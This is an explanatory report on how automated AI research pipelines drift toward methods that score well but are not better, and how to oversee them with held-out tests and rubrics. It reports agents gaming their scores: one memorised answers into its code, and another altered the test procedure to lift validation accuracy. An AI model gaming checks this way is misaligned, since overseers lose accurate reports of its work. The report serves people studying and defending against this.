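# AI agents that choose research methods by their ratings: how automated research drifts toward high scores and how to oversee it

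## What an automated research pipeline does and what it is scored on

An automated research pipeline is a series of steps from an idea through an experiment to a written result, with AI agents doing most of the work. An agent here is a language model that can act on a computer, for instance by editing files and running programs, and that decides what to do next based on the results. At many steps the agent has to choose a method, such as a training technique, a dataset, an analysis, or a way of testing or reporting. It usually chooses by trying something, getting a score, and using that score to guide the next attempt.

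The score is a proxy for whether the finding is correct and would hold up in new settings, which nobody can measure directly. When scores diverge from the quality of the findings, a pipeline that runs hundreds of trials can accumulate methods that score well but don't produce better findings.

### One turn of the loop

The simplest version of the loop is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in 2026. A person gives the agent a fixed dataset, a fixed scoring program and one file that it may edit. In Karpathy's setup, the file is a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. Each trial trains the model for five minutes. The scoring program measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it did not train on (fewer is better). An agent can run about twelve trials an hour, or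 roughly a hundred overnight.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, applied the same pattern to a real product. Their agents had to write a program that takes an error-prone computer transcript of someone reciting the Quran, works out which verses the person recited, and splits the transcript by verse. One turn went like this:

1. The agent proposes a single change, such as a rule that treats variant spellings as the same word, and saves a snapshot of the code before testing it.
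2. It runs the new program on the transcripts.
3. A scoring program, which the agent can read but not edit, compares the output with reference answers and returns a number.
4. If the number improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it resets the code to the previous snapshot. Between two equally good versions it should prefer the simpler one.
5. It adds a row to a log with the time, the snapshot, the parts of the score and the decision to keep or discard.

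The next turn starts from the version that was kept. The agent stops when it uses up its budget (30 experiments or one hour) or after about 15 experiments without an improvement. The usual name for this is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping the changes that raise the score, or lower it if the score counts errors.

The log keeps a snapshot of every experiment, so an outsider can replay the whole search, including the failed attempts. Someone who sees only a write-up of the best run can't tell whether it was the third attempt or the three-hundredth.

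### The score and what it stands for

In the recitation task the score is a sum of three errors:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{abstain error}$$

The score has terms for naming the wrong verses, putting words in the wrong verse, and failing to reject recordings that contain no recitation. Lower is better, and an empty program that rejects everything scores 2.0. True quality, as distinct from the score, is how well the program would do on a new user's recording.

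*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes true quality from the score. True quality is a function $q(x, y)$ of the task $x$ and the output $y$, and may have several dimensions, such as correctness, novelty and cost. The score is a function $e(\tau)$ of the run $\tau$ that produced the output. The pipeline optimises $e$ because nobody can compute $q$.

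Askarbekuly and colleagues showed how far $e$ and $q$ can separate by running two commercial coding agents on the task, three times each. All six runs independently arrived at the same general algorithm. Anthropic's Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. OpenAI's Codex continued for longer in most runs and averaged 0.007, which appears to be about ten times better, since lower scores are better. But the failure reports displayed the expected answers, and in each run Codex had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its code, largely as memorised answers to particular test recordings. This is reward hacking, which means improving the score in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. The rules did not forbid it, and the designers had left the loophole open by accident.

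Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. The same runs provide an example. Two reference answers were inconsistent with the labelling rules, so the answer key scored about 0.008 instead of zero. Two Codex runs scored below 0.008. In that range, a lower score reflected how a run treated the two faulty rows and gave almost no information about how it would perform on new recordings.

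The standard defence is to test results on held-out data, which the designers keep away from the search. In a follow-up study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out set of recordings, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex averaged 0.085 for detection and splitting combined, against 0.121 for Claude Code, so the agent that had gamed the visible score also had the better underlying method. Because four things changed at once, the study cannot tell which of them stopped the memorising, and three runs per agent on one task is a small sample. Still, the best program beat the company's hand-built one by about a factor of ten on held-out data and has replaced it in the product. Loops like this do produce real improvements, but the scores in the original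 study did not show how much of the improvement was real.

Much research has no scoring program, so the pipeline needs a judge, which is a person or AI model that reads research output and rates it. A judge could be a conference reviewer or a language model told to grade a draft from one to ten.

Drift is a gradual shift toward methods whose scores rise faster than their true quality, or rise while their quality falls. Selecting methods by an imperfect score is enough to cause it, even without any intent to deceive. Deliberate sabotage, in which an AI system knowingly corrupts research against its overseers' wishes, is a separate problem that calls for different evidence and defences.

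### How a rating reaches later choices

A rating affects the next decision most directly when the pipeline uses it to keep or discard a change. The rating then shapes what the pipeline is building, and its influence ends with the run unless someone uses the result in later work. If a change turns out to be bad, a person can find the snapshot and remove the change.

Ratings can also pass between runs and between agents through shared notes and leaderboards. Akhbari lists three forms of this memory: a library of reusable routines, a database of candidate solutions with their scores, and a condensed summary of past runs. Such memory saves each run from having to rediscover what the last one learned, but it can also spread a lucky score, because an agent that finds a method at the top of a leaderboard has good reason to build on it and little reason to rerun the original experiment. The designer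 may not have planned for this channel. In the recitation study, some agents wrote notes to "future runs" in their persistent memory without being asked.

Training on the ratings changes an agent most deeply because it alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. The agent can then carry this preference into projects with quite different scores. Project logs do not record the preference, and deleting a file will not remove it. According to Akhbari, the model inside a research system typically has fixed weights during the search, though it may have been fine-tuned earlier, so most of these pipelines do not train on their own ratings while they run. Their models still have habits from the developer's earlier training.

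### From outcome-gradable to hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a score can be trusted depends largely on the task. Scores are easiest to trust on outcome-gradable tasks, where a direct measurement determines success and nobody has to judge the write-up. Karpathy's loop is one such task, because it measures whether the model predicts the text better after five minutes of training. A mathematical proof that a proof-checking program can verify is an even clearer example.

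Hard-to-supervise tasks, at the other end, have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a safety technique that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Averaging over more reviewers would reduce random mistakes, but reviewers who share a weakness for, say, confident prose and clean graphs will agree on the wrong paper however many of them there are.

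*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares AI research systems by the evidence behind their output and the strongest claim that evidence supports. For systems that write algorithms or proofs, the evidence comes from unit tests, benchmarks or formal verifiers, and it supports the claim that the candidate meets the stated constraints. Robotic laboratories have assay readings and replication records, which support claims about the conditions of the experiment. Pipelines that write whole papers have benchmark results, execution records and review scores. Li thinks these show that the workflow can automate much of the production of research papers in constrained computational settings, but not that it makes discoveries across fields.

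Agents can game outcome-gradable tasks, as the recitation study shows, but a fresh measurement can expose the gaming with little effort. Most real projects mix outcome-gradable tasks with tasks that are not. Running an experiment may be easy to grade, while choosing the question and interpreting the answer are not, and a single score at the end covers all of it.

### The AI Scientist and its successors

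The best-known attempt to automate the whole research process is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators released in 2024. The first version modified code templates that people had written for it. A second version, released in 2025, dropped the templates and explored many branches of experiments before writing up a result.

Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes a system that starts from a general topic, surveys the literature, generates hypotheses and filters out those that are not novel. Other modules plan and run the experiments, analyse and plot the data, and write the paper. The system then reviews its own draft for flaws, so the paper is evaluated within the pipeline as well as at the end of it. The team built this pipeline around general-purpose models such as Claude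 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. Reviewers accepted one, which is not an impressive rate given that the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. The team withdrew all of the papers after the review, and an account of the system appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, called the papers "okay but not great". He estimated that a passable paper costs about $140 and takes about 15 hours, whereas a graduate student might need a semester for a first one. At that price, a pipeline can write many papers and submit the one that its own reviewer rates highest.

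Other systems have narrower goals and more objective scores. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites programs to improve their results on a metric that a human expert specifies. In an automated study of alignment methods, agents made successive changes to improve a single score.

### How much research companies now delegate

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. The company estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* explains that "led" means people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents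 were working on research and engineering inside the company at the same time.

The estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work is itself a model's judgment based on company records, though it may well be about right. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

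Some outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Readers cannot check most of the basis for these findings because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

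OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

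Agents are also getting better at choosing the next step. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult decision points from real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A step that matches the researcher's judgement may still not lead to a sound finding.

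In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

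A person still instructs and supervises Claude, even on tasks that Claude "leads". Anthropic's 26% figure does not measure how closely that person examines Claude's choice of method.

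## Why choosing methods by their scores favours methods that only look good

A method's score is its true quality plus an error. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring method out of many tends to keep one that is good but also has a large error in its favour. Some of that error is luck, which goes away on re-testing. The rest comes from a stable property of the method, such as a write-up style that the judge overrates, and remains however many times the same judge re-tests it.

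### Selection from noise

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good. On an endless test each would answer exactly half the questions correctly. The actual test has 2,000 questions, so each measured score misses 50% by a random amount, whose typical size (the standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. The 150 scores still average about 50%, but the agent reports only the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 150 lies on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, which is about 3 points. The log then shows an improvement from 50% to 53% when nothing has improved. For one method chosen in advance, the odds of such a lucky score would be less than 1 in 200. For the best of 150 it is the expected result.

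The excess grows slowly as more methods are tried. It is about 1.7 points for the best of 10 methods, 3.6 for the best of 1,000 and 4.3 for the best of 10,000. For very large $n$, the highest of $n$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard errors above the mean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this result in its analysis. At $n = 150$ the formula gives 3.2 standard errors, which is still too high.

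Three points is usually an overestimate, because in most pipelines all the methods answer the same 2,000 questions. If the test contains many easy questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between methods can change the ranking. If the errors of any two methods have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 3 points to 1.5. Successive versions of one program agree on most questions, and the correlation between their errors can be higher than 0.75.

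Real methods also differ in quality, and then selection does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for bell-curve errors: the share of an apparent advantage that one should expect to be real is

$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

If true accuracy varies between methods with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error is 1.1 points as before, this share is about 44%. The best-scoring of 150 methods will score 4 points above average but will be only 1.8 points better. Picking it was still the right choice, but the gain reported in the write-up will be more than twice the real one.

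An agent that reads each score before choosing its next attempt can do worse than this, because it can adapt to the quirks of the test. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of agents that operate computers, gives a small example. A coding agent had to find a method for choosing 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models. A validation program fitted each candidate method to five of them and measured the error on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. Over 34 candidates, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. None of this improvement carried over to a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw. The error on that model went from 3.90 percentage points to 4.00.

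A milder version of this problem appears on standard tests of research agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. If the agents had chosen their final entry by its score on the hidden test instead of the score that guided the search, they would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported metrics and to the use of one validation set for both the search and the final choice.

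When errors in a score follow a bell curve, a higher score always means higher expected quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. In this model, optimising the measure does little harm if the errors follow a bell curve. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring options.

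Research code can produce errors of this kind, because a single bug can leak the answers into the training data and raise a score by twenty points. Suppose, in the example above, that one method in a hundred has a bug that adds 20 points to its score without changing its quality. A search over 10 methods has about a 10% chance of including a bugged one, and a search over 150 has about a 78% chance. A bugged method wins whenever it is present. The winner's expected true advantage is therefore about 0.9 points after 10 methods but only 0.6 points after 150, so the longer search gives a worse result on average.

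### A worked example of drift

Now suppose the judge's error depends on the method. An agent has two ways of carrying out a research task. Method A is careful. The judge rates it a success 60% of the time, and its findings are right 55% of the time. Method B is polished. An agent using it might try several measures, report whichever came out best and write the result up confidently. The judge rates B a success 70% of the time, but B's findings are right only 30% of the time.

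At the start B gets 10% of the trials. After each round, the pipeline adjusts the methods' shares in proportion to their ratings. If $p_t$ is B's share in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.70\,p_t}{0.70\,p_t + 0.60\,(1-p_t)}.$$

In the first round this is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.54), so B's share rises from 10% to 11.5%. The ratio of B's trials to A's starts at 1/9 and grows by a factor of 0.70/0.60, or 7/6, each round. B has half the trials when $(7/6)^t = 9$, after $\ln 9 / \ln(7/6) \approx 14$ rounds.

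| Round | B's share of trials | Rated success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 63% | 46% |
| 14 | 49% | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 71% | 67% | 37% |
| 30 | 92% | 69% | 32% |

Someone watching the ratings sees steady progress, but only the mix of the two methods has changed, not the methods themselves. No agent has tried to mislead anyone. Collecting a thousand more ratings would not help, since they would only confirm that the judge prefers B.

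A smaller advantage slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the judge rated B a success 61% of the time instead of 70%, B would need about 133 rounds to reach half the trials. Those rounds would take a human research group a long time, but an agent that runs a dozen experiments an hour could finish them overnight.

A general rule covers any number of methods. If $r$ is a method's rating and $q$ its true success rate, the average true success rate changes each round by

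$$\Delta \bar{q} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, q)}{\bar{r}},$$

where the covariance and the average rating $\bar r$ weight each method by its share of trials. (Biologists will recognise a simple case of the Price equation.) In the first round of the example the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.10 × (−0.25) = −0.00225, and dividing by 0.61 gives a loss of 0.37 points. What matters is therefore how ratings and quality go together across the methods the agent can actually choose. A judge may track quality well across published papers and still track it badly across the variants that one agent produces. Checking enough of the rated successes by hand would cancel B's advantage.

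### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Luck and a judge's taste for polish are two of several reasons a method's score can differ from how well the method serves its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four such reasons in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and these often occur together.

The regressional effect means that choosing the highest score selects for noise as well as quality, as with the best of 150 methods. It is present whenever the score is inexact, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable. It is also the easiest effect to correct for, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can lower the winner's score to account for the noise, or measure the winner again on fresh data.

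In the extremal effect, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In the recitation study, for example, scores below about 0.008 reflected little except two faulty rows in the answer key. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. The extremal effect is harder to foresee, because the score is a good guide until the search goes past the cases on which people checked it.

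Scores can rise without any gain in quality when someone acts on a correlate of quality as if it were a cause. Careful researchers tend to report error bars and discuss limitations, so papers with those features are more reliable on average. But telling an agent to add these features doesn't make its research more careful. Presentation alone can also change scores. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting a paper's rhetoric, but not its content, changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it.

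The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own goal. Suppose a pipeline picks its starting model by a public benchmark. A company that wants its model chosen can tune the model to that benchmark, which makes the score a weaker guide to the model's other abilities. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" here, in which an incentive gives the second party a reason to raise the metric in a way the designer overlooked. The memorised verse numbers in the recitation study fit this description.

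These effects need different remedies. A larger test set reduces the regressional effect, but it does not correct a judge's bias toward confident prose.

### How far a search can go before it does harm

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how these effects build up, using language-model answers rather than research methods. They scored the answers with a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices between pairs of answers.

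In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The large model's score for that answer then stands for true quality. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model. The quantity $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model usually writes. It is 2.0 when $n$ is 150 and 3.2 when $n$ is 60,000. True quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls, while the score keeps climbing. The team chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000. That makes it more than a convenient curve drawn through known points.

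Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional effects and most of $\beta$ to extremal ones. Bell-curve noise alone could not have caused the decline, because with such noise true quality keeps rising with the score. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so a search could go further before true quality began to fall. Using a larger language model to write the answers made almost no difference to how far the score overstated quality. The study's GPT-3-era models were too weak to show adversarial effects, so Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating.

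*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the well-known bias towards longer answers did not prevent it.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe length of a search depends on the amount of data behind the score, which the 2022 study had left open. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The fit was excellent with noise-free labels. With noisy labels, $\log M$, which also grows slowly, fitted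 about as well.

These curves can't be used to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a research pipeline. But it's probably still true there that a judge trained on a fixed set of examples can support only a limited amount of searching, and that adding examples is an inefficient way to raise the limit.

### The human precedent

Human science was selecting methods by an imperfect score, the publication record, long before AI agents were. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argued that this is enough to spread poor methods even if every scientist is honest. Natural selection requires variation, consequences for survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Research practices meet these conditions because they vary, they affect who publishes enough to get a job, and students learn them from their supervisors.

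Their simulation has 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true effect with probability $W$ (its power, initially 0.8) and puts effort $e$, between 1 and 100, into rigour. Its false-positive rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e},$$

and it starts a new study at each time step with probability $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$, so rigour costs time. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a new one opens, which copies, with small random changes, the methods of the most successful laboratory in a random sample of ten.

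The formulas show directly what selection will favour. With power held at 0.8 and no replication studies, they give:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Of which true | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting value) | 5% | 8 | 5 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 69% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68 | 8 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as much, so in the simulation effort fell towards the minimum. Low-effort laboratories even find slightly more true effects, because effort in this model prevents false positives but does not help to detect true effects. But they also publish more false positives, so readers can no longer tell which papers to believe.

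Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. In the published version, *The natural selection of bad science*, effort still fell to the minimum when half of all studies were replications and each failed replication took away 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the paper. Replication could make careful laboratories better off on average. But a few careless ones always escaped being caught and had the highest totals, and new laboratories copied the top performers. A research pipeline that builds only on the top entry in a leaderboard selects methods in the same way.

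The result has held up reasonably well. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent rebuild of the simulation, which the lead programmer began without the original authors' involvement. The rebuild exposed a coding error that made laboratories always use the initial replication rate instead of their own. In the corrected version, laboratories briefly do almost nothing but careless replications before they return to careless new work. The end state is the same, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction that left their conclusions unchanged.

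The more serious criticism is that the 2016 article offers no full sensitivity analysis of its assumptions, although it says its conclusion should hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output. Its real-world evidence is suggestive at best. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and did not improve. That fits the theory, but it would also fit inertia. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) extended the original model so that laboratories could also spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses more likely to be true. In their model, this can keep good science going despite the pressure to publish.

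The precedent is worrying for AI pipelines mainly because an agent can copy a method from a leaderboard in seconds, while a new generation of laboratories takes years. Pipelines do have one advantage, which is that someone chooses the score and can change it quickly, whereas no single person sets the rewards of academic science.

### A literature short of null results

The A and B example started with B at 10% of trials. A real agent's starting mixture comes largely from the published literature, through its training data and the papers it looks up. That literature has already been through the selection that Smaldino and McElreath describe.

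*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calls the resulting distortion the null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses are presented as successful, but a large project that repeated 100 studies replicated only about 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan puts the gap at roughly 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. All three fields are known for replication problems, and the gap would probably be much smaller in mathematics or engineering. A failed replication can also be wrong, so 36% is only an approximation of the share of findings that are true.

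A typical failure would involve "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. A large and coherent body of papers supports it, but a later preregistered study across many laboratories found little support. An agent that retrieves mostly the earlier papers could propose it as a promising new direction. Search tools make this more likely, because a query phrased around a hypothesis resembles the abstracts that support it more than the records of failed attempts to confirm it.

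Chauhan also argues that pipelines amplify the gap by a factor of 1.4 when they retrieve papers, 1.3 when they summarise them and 1.2 when an AI judge rates the outcome, for a total of about 2.2. These factors deserve little weight because they are rounded guesses based on related studies, and nobody has measured them in a working pipeline. Chauhan presents them as first-order estimates and bases the argument on the direction of the effect, which is plausible because an agent cannot retrieve a null result that nobody published.

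In the worked example, if a biased literature led B to begin with half the trials instead of a tenth, the agent would start where it would otherwise be after 14 rounds of drift. The agent's own output can then widen the gap if it enters the literature. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents that speed up analysis without collecting new evidence from the world can produce "an abundance of plausible positives", and recommends experiments designed to refute the hypothesis.

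### When selection does not cause drift

Choosing methods by an imperfect score often works, as it did for the recitation program that replaced the company's hand-built one. By the covariance formula, average quality rises whenever higher-rated methods tend to be better, even if every rating is inflated. If a judge overrates every method by ten points, their ranking stays the same. Selection can favour worse methods when the judge overrates some more than others and the agent can move towards the most overrated ones.

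Removing any one of the three conditions for natural selection also stops the process. If the agent can change the training method but not how the result is tested or reported, there may be no method B available. If each project starts afresh, without leaderboards or notes from earlier runs, a lucky or overrated method does not carry over to later projects. And if the ratings do not decide what happens next, their bias does not affect which methods spread. Each of these restrictions also holds back good methods, which spread through the same channels.

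Ordinary machine-learning research seems to overfit its tests less than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation score and true performance stays small when an agent repeatedly queries the same validation set. The answer, as the title suggests, is that a method described in a few words has little room for memorised test answers, unlike a program with 41 verse numbers written into it. How often a test can be reused depends on the length of these descriptions as well as on the test's size.

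Reviewers can also change how they judge, and Liu and colleagues model authors and reviewers who adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgement from surface signs. If $y$ is the share of reviews that are quick, the advantage of work designed for acceptance is $\alpha + \beta y$, where $\alpha$ is its advantage when all review is careful and $\beta$ is the amount added when all review is quick. When $\alpha$ is negative and $\alpha + \beta$ is positive, such work has an advantage only if $y$ exceeds $-\alpha/\beta$. Reviewers have a similar threshold, because a large number of submissions makes careful checking more burdensome.

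Under these conditions the model has two stable states. In one, careful review and exploratory work sustain each other and no drift occurs. In the other, quick review and work designed for acceptance sustain each other, and nobody gains by changing alone. The rules are the same in both, so which state a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each side adapts. The parameters are illustrative and can't show which state any real conference is in. But the model does suggest that careful checking is easier to maintain from the beginning than to restore later, when a temporary or partial effort may fall short of the threshold and fade.

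## Choosing between measured results, rubrics and AI reviewers as the score

Before an agent runs its first experiment, someone must choose the score it will try to raise. A program can measure a result directly, such as a model's accuracy on a test. Where no direct measurement exists, an expert can write a rubric, a list of specific conditions that a judge checks one by one. The easiest option to set up is an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the finished paper and gives it an overall mark.

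Li offers a rough way to compare these options, in which an evaluator's strength is proportional to its independence from the system it evaluates, times its reliability, times its grounding in the world. An evaluator that does very badly on one of these is therefore weak even if it does well on the others. A language model that grades its own paper has little independence, and a reviewer that sees only the text has little contact with the experiments.

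### Measured results

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, which can use two scoring programs. One scores candidates during the search, and the other scores only the method the search selects. When an agent drafts the task, a separate judge checks that the two programs use different data.

In one experiment, the system tried to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the best run raised accuracy on the validation problems from about 53% to 72%. The team then retrained the selected programs and tested them on problems that the search had never used. The best program reached 68%, compared with 48% for the original, a gain about as large as the one on the validation problems.

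A score like this shows that a number improved under the test conditions, but not why it improved or what got worse. The gains in the mathematics experiment came from combining techniques other researchers had already published, which is useful engineering but not a new finding. In another task, on tables of data, the system raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) while ordinary accuracy fell. An agent can also get a high measured score by memorising the answers, as Codex did in the recitation study.

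The main running cost is computing. One of Sakana's tasks allowed four high-end graphics processors for up to three hours per round, so a campaign of 20 rounds could use 240 processor-hours. This expense pushes designers toward smaller, shorter tests, which give noisier scores.

A bigger limitation is that many research questions have no metric to improve. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 follow-up projects from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. About half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma behaviour stops matching simulations. An agent on such a project has to work out which experiment would answer the question, and no single metric measures whether it chose well.

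### Writing a rubric before the run

Rubrics make it possible to grade projects of this kind. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and stated what it would have to achieve. The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the task, then had to do the research and write it up. The judge used one rubric for the agent's conduct and another for the required files and the scientist's standard of success. None of the 135 papers that nine agents submitted met every condition.

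A designer can follow the same approach:

1. State what the agent must keep fixed, such as the dataset, the baseline and the way of testing, and what it is free to explore.
2. List the conditions on conduct. These determine whether anyone should believe the submission, whatever its result. For example, every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs, and the code must match the method in the text.
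3. List the conditions for scientific success separately, such as the accuracy the method has to reach or the comparisons it has to include.
4. Turn each condition into a question that a judge can answer from the files. "Is the evaluation rigorous?" invites an overall impression. "Did the agent save its analysis plan before the first evaluation?" has an answer in the timestamps.
5. Give the agent all the conditions before it starts.
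6. Decide in advance how many of the conditions a submission must meet.

Conduct should be scored separately from success because a careful study can fail to find what it was looking for, but it should still meet every condition on conduct. If all the conditions go into one total, strong results can also make up for an invented number.

Lee and colleagues report a strict grade, which requires every condition, and a looser one, which requires 90% of them. The looser grade may be reasonable for scientific success, but it's risky for conduct. If there are 20 conditions on conduct, a submission could break two and still pass, including the one against inventing results.

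Strict grading does make the judge's own mistakes matter more. Suppose a submission must meet all 40 conditions in a rubric, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the conditions that a submission meets. A flawless submission then passes only $0.98^{40} \approx 45\%$ of the time. In the benchmark, the judge (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) graded everything four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. If the judge's mistakes were independent, this rule would raise the pass rate to about 91%. A person has to find the mistakes that the judge makes every time, which is easier if the judge explains its grades. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, the judge marked each condition as pass, fail or undetermined, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence.

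Disclosing the conditions lets the agent tailor its paper to them. Lee and colleagues disclose them anyway, so that the challenge is doing the research rather than guessing the judge's criteria. Disclosure works best when meeting a condition requires doing the research. An agent can satisfy "the paper discusses its limitations" by adding one paragraph, but to satisfy "the logs cover every random seed" it has to run the experiment with every seed or forge the logs.

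An agent took about 14 hours to produce a submission and grading it took about 28 minutes, but the expert's time is the scarcer resource. An AI model drafted the benchmark's task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits, or about seven per project.

Rubrics typically fail by leaving out a condition that nobody thought to include. In Sakana's mathematics experiment, the instructions asked the agent to improve the training program but did not say that the test procedure had to stay the same. In two of three runs, one agent changed the procedure so that the model answered each problem several times and submitted its most common answer. This raised validation accuracy without improving the training. The scoring program did not catch the change, and neither did the rubric, though one more condition would have covered it. The researchers found it only when they went through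 the programs by hand.

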